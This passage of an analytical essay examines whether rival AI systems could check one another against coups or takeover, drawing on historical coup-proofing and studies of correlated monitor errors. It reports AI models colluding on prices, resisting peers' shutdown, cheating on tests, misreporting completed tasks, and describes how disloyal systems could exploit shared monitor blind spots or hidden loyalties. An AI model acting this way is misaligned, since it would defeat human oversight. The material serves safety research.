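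AI systems might not need to make a deal with one another to take power from people. Hernán Cortés fought other Spaniards while conquering the Aztec empire, and Francisco Pizarro fought a civil war with some of his countrymen while still conquering Peru, but these rivalries saved neither empire. Similarly, AI systems from two companies could compete for control of a country and leave its people powerless whichever won. Haydar protected Hafez al-Assad from Rifaat in 1984 because he wanted Assad to remain president. A force that opposed Rifaat only to take power for itself would have been of little use to Assad.

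### Whether informing would pay

A conspiracy among a few AI systems is easy to organize, but any of them could also expose it. An informer might gain more from a government reward than from an uncertain share of what the conspirators hope to seize, and people can encourage informing by explicitly offering such rewards.

Competition authorities do so with leniency programs, which promise immunity to the first cartel member to confess. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. As Idowu and colleagues explain, such a program starts a race to confess, since every member knows that another may confess first.

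Whether an AI system would join the race depends on what it wants. Suppose three systems have a 50% chance of seizing power together, and would split the world's resources equally if they succeeded and get nothing if they failed. Suppose also that people believe a true accusation 80% of the time, and that an informer gets nothing if it is not believed.

A system that values resources in direct proportion to their amount expects one-sixth of the world from the plot, so people would have to offer it at least 21% of the world to make informing worthwhile. Nobody is likely to make or keep such a promise. Another system might want much less, and get 90% as much satisfaction from 1% of the world as from a third. If a third is worth 1 to that system, the plot is worth 0.5 and informing in return for 1% is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so it informs. It would join the plot if people believed true accusations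 less than about 56% of the time.

Fear of other informers makes the plot less attractive. If each of the other two systems has a 30% chance of informing, the chance that neither does is 49%. The plot's value to the easily satisfied system then falls to about 0.25, and the share of the world needed to win over the greedier one falls to about 10%.

People have one advantage over AI conspirators in making these offers, because a government can offer a reward in a contract that courts can enforce. AI systems planning to overthrow the legal order cannot rely on its courts to enforce their bargains with one another. They might instead arrange for each to keep some independent power after the takeover, or use the inspection methods the essay describes, though nobody knows whether those methods would work.

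Judging accusations could be harder than rewarding them. A cartel member can hand over emails and minutes that investigators can understand. An AI system might report a suspicious pattern in another system's internal calculations, which few people could check. Disloyal systems could also make false reports against loyal ones. If every system accused the others, people might be unable to tell which to believe, and a system that foresaw this would expect to gain little from telling the truth. Idowu and colleagues add that systems might take turns colluding and confessing to collect rewards, and that a threat of punishment means little to a system whose developer can reset or slightly modify it and give it a new identity.

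Some plots, such as a system's attempt to copy itself onto outside computers, would leave evidence that people can understand. Conspirators might avoid such methods for that reason, but this would at least restrict what they could do. The argument for rewarding informers is therefore strongest while people can still follow most of what the systems do.

### How far AI systems resemble rival forces

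De Bruin's first condition for a counterweight is a separate chain of command. Systems from different companies usually meet it while the companies operate them, since one company's executives cannot give orders to another's systems. They may not meet it once a military buys them all and puts them under one commander. The systems may also share weaknesses that don't appear on an organization chart. Forethought warns that a rushed military might let one company's AI design most of its equipment, reusing the same software throughout. A hacker who found a few flaws could then take control of systems that officially belonged to separate forces.

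AI systems are less certain to have separate interests than rival security forces are. A guardsman's interest in his own pay and career may conflict with an army officer's. An AI system's aims, if it has any of its own, come from its training, and competing companies train their systems in broadly similar ways. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that such training could give systems on opposite sides of a conflict reasons to escape human control. If the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries were both severely misaligned, meaning that their aims conflicted with those of the people they served, they might cooperate against both governments even though they wanted different things. Sudan's army and the RSF cooperated against Bashir in the same way, although they were rivals.

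Fear of being disbanded gave many guards a reason to resist coups, but it may have the opposite effect on AI. A presidential guard could expect to keep its position as long as the president did. An AI company retires its models when it has better ones, so a model that wanted to keep operating would have reason to fear its present operators as well as any new ones. Burkina Faso's presidential guard was in that position when it faced dissolution, and it staged a coup. A developer could try to train a model not to mind being replaced. That would remove a motive to defect, but also the motive that De Bruin found most important in resistance to coups.

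Guards also resist coups by physically blocking them. An AI system that only reads another system's messages and reports on them is more like one of Hafez al-Assad's intelligence agencies than like Haydar's tanks, because somebody else has to act on its reports. Davidson's system with the power to shut down a robot can intervene, but that power brings back the guardianship dilemma. A plotter who controlled the shutdown system could not make the robots attack, but he could disable them all while a few loyal soldiers took the palace. Forethought's human-controlled off-switches pose the same danger if too few people control them.

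Speed could help either side. Kenya's coup lasted hours and the Damascus standoff lasted weeks. AI systems could act much faster than a cabinet could meet, so a counterweight might have to decide for itself whether a coup was taking place. An operator who allowed this would be trusting its judgment when a mistake would do the most harm. But a government could install new AI guards much faster than it could recruit and train soldiers, which would shorten the dangerous period before a new guard is ready.

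Rapid progress also makes a balance between AI systems hard to maintain, because one system could outgrow another much faster than an army could outgrow a presidential guard. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario with three American companies, in which the two followers are only a month behind the leader. If capability, on some measure, doubles every year, a one-month lead makes the leader's system about 6% more capable. If AI-run research makes capability double every two weeks, the same lead makes the leader's system about four and a half times as capable. Cotra worries that no rival's system could then protect people from the leader's, and that they might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

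AI systems are easy to copy, so a disloyal one can gain a larger force without the risk a guard commander would take in choosing and persuading each new recruit. If AI systems also write a company's code and help train its next models, they may be able to pass their disloyalty on to those models. Forethought describes how an executive could have one generation of systems insert secret loyalties into the next, until disloyal systems reached the military.

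But being software also makes AI systems easier to inspect. Testers can observe how the same model behaves in thousands of imaginary coups, which no ruler could do with a general. Forethought also suggests recording a digital fingerprint of a model as soon as its training ends, so that people can check later that nobody has altered it. Hafez al-Assad had no comparable way to check whether Rifaat had changed since he appointed him. However, the fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty inserted during training, and a disloyal model might recognize the tests and behave well.

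When security forces accuse each other, a ruler has to know which to believe. Hafez had known Haydar for years, received separate reports from several security chiefs, and could recognize a tank on the road to Damascus as a threat. People supervising very capable AI may not understand its actions well enough to recognize an attack, so mutual checking could fail even if the systems don't collude. A monitor trained on people's approval has no incentive to report attacks that people would fail to recognize even after looking carefully. Two systems could then argue against each other as hard as they can without helping the human judge decide which to believe.

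### What would make an AI system resist

Most of the suggested safeguards would make an AI system refuse to join a coup but would not make it resist one. Forethought's first rule is that AI should obey the law and refuse orders to break it. A weapon that followed this rule would not attack the legislature, but it might do nothing while other weapons did, like the inactive 90% in Davidson's example.

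Forethought does suggest one form of active resistance, in which AI systems would alert several independent people whenever somebody asked for help with a coup. An alert might reach officials early enough to stop a plot, and the system would not need weapons to send it. Alerts work best against a plotter who has to ask a loyal system for help, which he may never need to do if he already has disloyal ones.

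A developer could go further and train military AI to defend the constitutional government by force. The system would then need to identify which side that was. In a disputed election, or after a court had ruled against a president, both sides might claim that the law supports them. Forethought considers training AI to predict how a committee would interpret the rules, but points out that this could let the committee stage a coup. It prefers a system that predicts what the members would decide if they were acting in good faith, though it admits this is less well defined. Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised the opposite worry that AI might enforce existing law too well, since the United States began with an illegal break from Britain.

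Forethought also tentatively suggests a rule that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. They could fight foreign invaders or other AI systems inside the country, but only human soldiers could act against a human rebellion. Loyal weapons could then fight disloyal ones without being able to shoot protesters. But the weapons could not stop human soldiers from seizing power, so preventing a coup would still depend on the army's loyalty.

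Developers could also give some systems the job of catching others. Idowu and colleagues describe "shadow agents" that observe a group of AI systems without taking part in its work and earn rewards only for detecting collusion. A shadow agent would have a clear incentive to report collusion, as long as its training had made it want the reward. But it might learn to report whatever its supervisors found convincing. *If Anyone Builds It* would add that rewards work only while humans control them.

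The people who own the systems may have a more dependable incentive. If one company's AI seized power, the executives and employees of its competitors could lose their businesses and perhaps their freedom. They would have much the same reason to fight as the officers of a rival guard, and they could order their own systems to help the government. Those systems would have to obey their developers and have enough access to help in time, but they would not need any interests of their own. The companies would also have to be real rivals. Two that depended on the same investor or government might wait to see who was winning, as most officers do in a coup.

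### Human plotters and AI that defects on its own

That incentive is most useful against a human plotter. An executive who has secretly corrupted his own company's systems still does not control those of other companies. To gain control of a rival's systems, he must recruit an insider there or break into its computers, and either could expose him. The rival's systems can obstruct him just by following their own company's instructions.

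A system that defects on its own presents a different problem, because whatever made it disloyal may have affected its rivals too. One company's executive has no reason to expect a competitor's AI to share his ambitions. But if disloyalty arises from common training methods, a disloyal system might have good reason to expect its rivals to share its ambitions, and could look for allies among the systems meant to stop it.

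The safeguards therefore protect against different threats:

| Threat | Systems from several companies | Command divided among several people |
|---|---|---|
| An executive hides a loyalty in his company's systems | Helps, if the other systems resist | Helps little, since hidden orders bypass the chain of command |
| A head of state orders all military AI to seize power | Helps little, since all of it obeys him | Helps, if the other commanders refuse |
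| An outsider hacks military AI | Helps, unless the systems share flaws | Helps little |
| One company's AI defects on its own | Helps, if the others do not join it | Helps little |
| Several companies' AI systems defect together | Does not help | Helps little |

Forethought's two main recommendations, using multiple suppliers and dividing command, complement each other. The head of state is the one threat in the table that multiple suppliers do little to stop while all the systems remain obedient, and dividing command covers that threat. A head of state's plot may also be the easiest to carry out. A president can prepare in public and describe the preparations as ordinary military command, whereas a company executive has to hide his, and someone might discover the secret loyalty years later by testing a stored copy of the model. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United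 States at roughly 10%, about the same as his estimate for an AI takeover, but called the figure "very made up".

Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can hide disloyal aims of their own. A plotter could use a huge number of AI researchers to design the loyalty and train the system to pass particular tests, whereas a system acting alone would have to work out how to pass tests it had never seen. If he is right, rival systems will face secret loyalties first, and those are the threat they are better suited to stop. The two threats could also arrive together. A plotter might seize power with AI that he believed was loyal to him, and the AI might later remove him, as a guard commander might.

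Keeping several companies roughly level would keep mutual checking possible, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves each company less time to make its own systems safe, which could make all of them more likely to defect. Combining the companies into one government project might slow the race and make it harder for foreign spies to steal the models. Forethought acknowledges those advantages but advises against such a project unless other dangers make it necessary, because one organization would supply all the most capable AI and nobody outside it would have systems good enough to inspect its work.

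## Experiments and deployments: do different AI models fail separately and report one another?

Several AI monitors protect people better than one only if they do not all miss the same bad acts. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of bad acts. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same act 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If 30% of each monitor's misses come from one shared blind spot, all three miss the same act about 3% of the time, roughly 30 times as often.

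The chance that n monitors all miss a bad act is

ρq + (1 − ρ)qⁿ

where q is the share of bad acts that each monitor misses and ρ is the share of those misses that comes from the blind spot. In the example, the first term is 3% and the second is 0.07%. Extra monitors shrink only the second term:

| Monitors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 30% of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
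| 2 | 1% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.0% |

The second monitor helps a lot, but later ones add little. Cutting the shared portion from 30% to 10% would lower the figure for three monitors to about 1.1%. Adding more monitors without cutting the shared portion could not lower it that far.

This simplification treats each bad act as falling in either every monitor's blind spot or none, although two monitors may share a weakness that a third lacks. It also assumes that bad acts fall into the blind spot by chance. A disloyal system with information about the blind spot could act only within it, and all the monitors would miss everything it did.

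In the formula, ρ is also the correlation between any two monitors' misses, so it is roughly comparable with correlations researchers have measured in real models.

### Similar mistakes from different developers

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure of the form

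(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of answers if their errors were independent, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence in each answer.

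Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by their accuracy on difficult multiple-choice questions, then compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose strongly with capability. Question difficulty explained little of the rise, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was 42% among 349 models on one public leaderboard and 60% among 71 models on another, compared with 13% and 33% for random choices. On the second leaderboard, agreement depended more on the models' accuracy than on who had built them. The researchers estimated that, when both were wrong, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same answer about 60%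 of the time. For two models from different companies whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average, the figure was about 74%. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points.

Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of this pattern. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of questions and capable models answer those questions correctly. These questions would account for 5% of the recorded errors of a model that scores 60%, but 20% for a model that scores 90%. Two strong models would then seem to share errors on questions they had both answered correctly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this problem in a different task, estimating quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, but removing them hardly changed the result.

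### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors were correlated, so the nine together provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. This estimate comes from the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6 independent ones.

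Two other studies reached similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight models as judges that picked the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, many from the same model families, to check product information for online shops.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
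| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In the *SynthAVE* panel, the correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families. Using several developers therefore made the judges less correlated, but still far from independent.

Kohli's data can also be used to test the formula for monitors. On average, the nine judges were wrong on about 32% of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item. With ρ at 0.39, the formula predicts 127 such items, and the actual number was 51. The formula's prediction was therefore about 2.5 times too high, while the prediction from independence was more than 50 times too low.

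Many of Kohli's sentence pairs were ambiguous, because a third came from the group on which people disagreed most. Models that read ambiguous sentences the same way might not miss the same acts of sabotage. Models seem to fail together less often when the answers are clear. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), models from four families all gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 hard science questions, but to none of 530 mathematics questions.

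Correlations can also overstate how alike models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so even unrelated models would show some correlation. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement depend on how the researcher expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions the study includes. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) traced much of the pattern in its multiple-choice data to models preferring certain answer letters, which has nothing to do with shared gaps in knowledge.

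Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much pairs of models failed together, allowing for how tempting each wrong answer was to other models. They compared 38 models on ten sets of test questions. To judge how differently two models produce text, they compressed the models' answers to unrelated prompts, together and separately, since texts with shared patterns compress better together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.17 for the most similar fifth or so of pairs and 0.09 for the most different. The most different pairs therefore had about half as much shared failure as the most similar, though still more than chance would predict.

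Using a different type of model may make errors more independent than using a model from a different developer. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared chatbot-style models with RoBERTa, an older kind of language model that researchers train to sort texts into categories. On two tasks, the chatbot-style models' errors overlapped about 2.2 times as much with one another's as with RoBERTa's. Adding a simple, specialized detector to a panel of powerful models might therefore help, even if the detector is less capable overall.

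It is less certain that similarity still grows with capability. The 2025 studies used models that are now well out of date, and one newer result suggests the opposite. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. That study had only 62 tasks, so the true figure for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.36. In the forecasting study, however, models from the same two developers made very similar errors. Similarity evidently depends on the task as well as the models, so nobody can safely apply a correlation from exam questions to the detection of sabotage.

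### Whether judges favor their own kind

A monitor might also miss bad acts because it is lenient toward systems like itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The relationship remained after they controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A judge can favor similar models without any loyalty to them, because it will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer, whichever model wrote it.

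Newer studies of judges watching agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools) found much smaller effects. In *INFUSE* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged whether hidden instructions had hijacked an agent. The OpenAI judge was 2.4 percentage points more lenient toward agents from its own family. *BAITBENCH* (2026) looked for leniency toward agents that had taken dishonest shortcuts and found none for Claude judges. Its estimate for GPT judges was 2.5 points, but the margin of error included zero.

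*aipsy-judge* (2026), which concerns the psychological safety of chatbots, reports a larger bias. A Gemini judge scored its own outputs almost a full point higher than judges from OpenAI and Anthropic did. But about 0.7 of that point reflects general leniency rather than favoritism, since Gemini's average score across all outputs was 4.56, compared with 4.05 and 3.67 for the others.

### Which models reported a cheating teammate

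To report another system, an AI model must be willing to speak up as well as able to notice. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, tested this with 420 teams, each with three copies of one model and a fourth member whose messages the researchers had written. Every agent had a programming task that it could not complete honestly, because one test contradicted the instructions. In a third of the teams, the fourth member said that it had cheated and that everyone did. The researchers checked whether the agents' final reports to the user mentioned this.

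Claude Opus 5.5 reported the teammate in 90% of cases, or 97% when the team knew that a human auditor would read its messages. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 87% of cases either way. The other five models, from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, did so in 0% to 20% of cases. Across all seven models, expecting an auditor raised reporting only from 29% to 31%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

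The low reporting rates came about in different ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never read the teammate's message, because it finished as soon as its own tests passed. The DeepSeek and Gemini models nearly always read the message but rarely reported it. All five of these models also cheated in most of their own attempts, while the Claude models never did. The experiment therefore can't show whether a model that cheats would report a teammate for something it had not done itself. The teammate had also confessed, so the agents did not need to detect anything, whereas a disloyal system would presumably keep quiet.

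The results nevertheless suggest that developers' models differ far more in conduct than in their mistakes on exams. When the teammate sent no message, Anthropic's Claude models never cheated, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in every attempt, and the rest cheated in about 80% of attempts. If an operator picked three of the six developers at random, half of the possible panels would include a Claude model, which stayed honest on these tasks. That is some support for using several suppliers, though the other half would contain only models that usually cheated.

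Monitors that talk to the systems they watch may also start to behave like them. The teammate's confession raised the share of DeepSeek agents that cheated from 78% to 98%, while an honest message lowered it to 45%. Some agents described cheating as the norm of a team they had just joined. Aiello (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, found that models often dropped their own judgment after reading a peer's answer and explanation, and that larger models were not reliably better at resisting. Operators could reduce this risk by having each monitor record its verdict before it sees anyone else's.

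Copies of one model do not always act together. According to tbreak, a technology news site, Google DeepMind set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. After one agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, fake solutions spread to the remaining problems within 27 minutes. But another group of agents examined the fakes, warned their peers, stopped work and filed complaints, all without human prompting. Both groups ran the same model, so the difference in their behavior must have come from chance or from what each agent had seen and done during the task. Even so, the complaints came from among the same 100 agents, and they would have achieved little unless somebody read them.

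### Protection, rivalry and collusion

Models may also protect one another from people. Potter and colleagues found in experiments that models sometimes resisted the shutdown of another AI agent, and the researchers call this behavior peer preservation. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five models from different developers, found the same tendency, which was stronger when the other agent had a record of working well with the model. The replication confirmed the direction of most of the original results but not their size, and some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points.

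When the replication replaced the threatened agent with a human employee who would lose his job, the four models tested protected the employee about as much, so the behavior may not be solidarity among machines. Within one family of models, the larger ones generally showed less of this protective behavior. The danger for operators is similar whatever the motive, because a monitor that has worked well with another system for months may not report it if doing so would get it shut down. Some rulers rotated their officers to prevent the same kind of attachment.

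Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how far five models acted as though other models' welfare mattered. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more for models of their own family than for others. That is a reason to choose a monitor from a different developer, although a model that shows concern for another's welfare would not necessarily hide its misconduct.

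Conflicting assignments can lead AI systems to work against one another even when they are copies of the same model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one Claude model each had to convert the same software into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. They soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging one another's work.

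The rivalry did not always last. The newest model tested, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of its runs, and in many of those runs the agents explained the misunderstanding and asked a person to step in. This was the best outcome for a software project, but the same ability to make peace would be a drawback for a government that relies on two hostile systems to block each other.

In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents ran competing shops, each with orders to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed the channel, the agents still matched one another's prices through the public listings. Limiting communication, one of Drexler's main obstacles to collusion, was not enough to prevent it here. But all the agents were Claude models facing the same costs, so they could easily predict what the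 others would do. Price-fixing also benefits every seller, while a plot against an operator might offer little to a system that does not seek power.

Monitors also need to recognize false information from other systems. Anthropic gave models reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. When that source lied most often, Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better, so growing capability seems to help mutual checking in this respect.

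A monitor's own reports may be false too. In *Coercion and Deception in AI to AI Management*, models managed AI subordinates that would not do their work. Grok and Gemini threatened their subordinates and then told people the task was complete, while Anthropic's models did neither.

### Several suppliers at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense has bought AI from several companies since at least July 2025, when it chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. At the end of August 2026, it added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to a department-wide portal that already offered Google's Gemini, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

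A dispute with Anthropic, whose models were the first of their kind on classified military networks, had shown the Pentagon the danger of relying on a single company. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the Trump administration responded in February 2026 by designating it a supply chain risk and barring it from federal contracts. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, concluded that the military could not let one company control its rules and policies.

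Michael wanted alternatives so that no company could decide what the military may do, whereas Forethought wants several suppliers as a defense against hidden loyalties. A portal that offers three models serves his purpose even if none of them checks another's work. It is unclear whether the Pentagon also uses any of these systems to check the others.

The two aims can even conflict. A company that refuses to let the military use its AI for domestic surveillance is a check on the government, but a government with other suppliers can get around the refusal by using them instead. Toh and Mullins write that the Pentagon's deals with other companies appear to give it more control over how it uses their models. Biddle (2026) found in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon also wanted an AI tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates".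 There are ordinary reasons for this, since a model that refuses any request mentioning weapons is of little use to an army. But if every supplier meets the same demand, their systems will become more alike in how rarely they refuse, which matters when someone gives an illegal order.

Replacing Anthropic took months. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that in September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October. In late October, Toh and Mullins still thought it unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement, and cited reports that it was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. The Pentagon had contracts with four companies but could not readily swap one company's system for another's. If it had needed to shut out a disloyal system within hours, the other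 contracts would have been little help.

### What checking costs

The computing cost of checking can be small per item but large compared with the cost of the work being checked. Ozer and colleagues spent $51 running their main experiment and another $26 having two models from different companies judge 1,452 pieces of text from it. The judging cost about two cents per item but raised the total cost by about half.

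Human time is likely to cost more. The two judges disagreed on 85 items, or about 6%, and a researcher had to settle each one. At that rate, a company checking a million items a day would have nearly 60,000 disagreements to settle. The three judges in *INFUSE* disagreed more often, on 9% of cases. A majority vote would avoid the human work, but it would also discard correct warnings from a single judge.

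Adding judges may not improve accuracy. Kohli's nine models together were at best negligibly more accurate than the best one alone, and on one set of questions the panel scored 78% while the best model scored 84%. More sophisticated weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, did better by giving less weight to models that behaved alike, which raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a simple majority vote. But the main purpose of a counterweight is to protect against disloyalty, which accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't measure, and a single excellent judge offers no protection if it is disloyal.

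Using several systems to look for mistakes has a clearer benefit. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that models found when they reviewed the same work. Two sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while sessions with different models shared 37% to 46%. A different model therefore added more new findings than a second session with the same model, though each one also gave someone more to verify.

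False alarms depend on how an operator combines the monitors. Suppose a million acts include 100 bad ones, and each monitor misses 10% of bad acts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The table uses the same simplification as before, applied to both kinds of error:

| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, 30% shared | Bad acts missed, independent errors | Bad acts missed, 30% shared |
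|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Any one of three | 29,700 | 23,800 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| At least two of three | 300 | 3,200 | 2.8 | 5.0 |

If the monitors erred independently, requiring two to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms and still catch 97 of the 100 bad acts. If they shared errors, the same rule would produce about ten times as many false alarms and miss nearly twice as many bad acts. Either way, most alarms would be false because bad acts are so rare.

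Real judges may be much less reliable than these imaginary ones. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), AI judges disagreed with human raters on 15% to 41% of tests of AI agents, depending on the model and the language. Those figures include both false alarms and missed misconduct, so they cannot be compared directly with the 1% in the table. Some of the disagreement arose because the human raters and the AI judges defined failure differently. For example, if an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the human raters counted that as a failure, but some of the judges did not.

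None of these figures measures delay. Monitors take as long as the slowest one if they run at the same time, or the sum of their times if they run in sequence. A few seconds would hardly matter for a report read the next day, but could matter a great deal for a weapon or an attack on a computer network. The figures also leave out the engineering work of giving one company's monitor access to another's system. The Pentagon's difficulty in removing Claude suggests that such work can be slow, although replacing a supplier is a larger job than adding a second one to monitor it.
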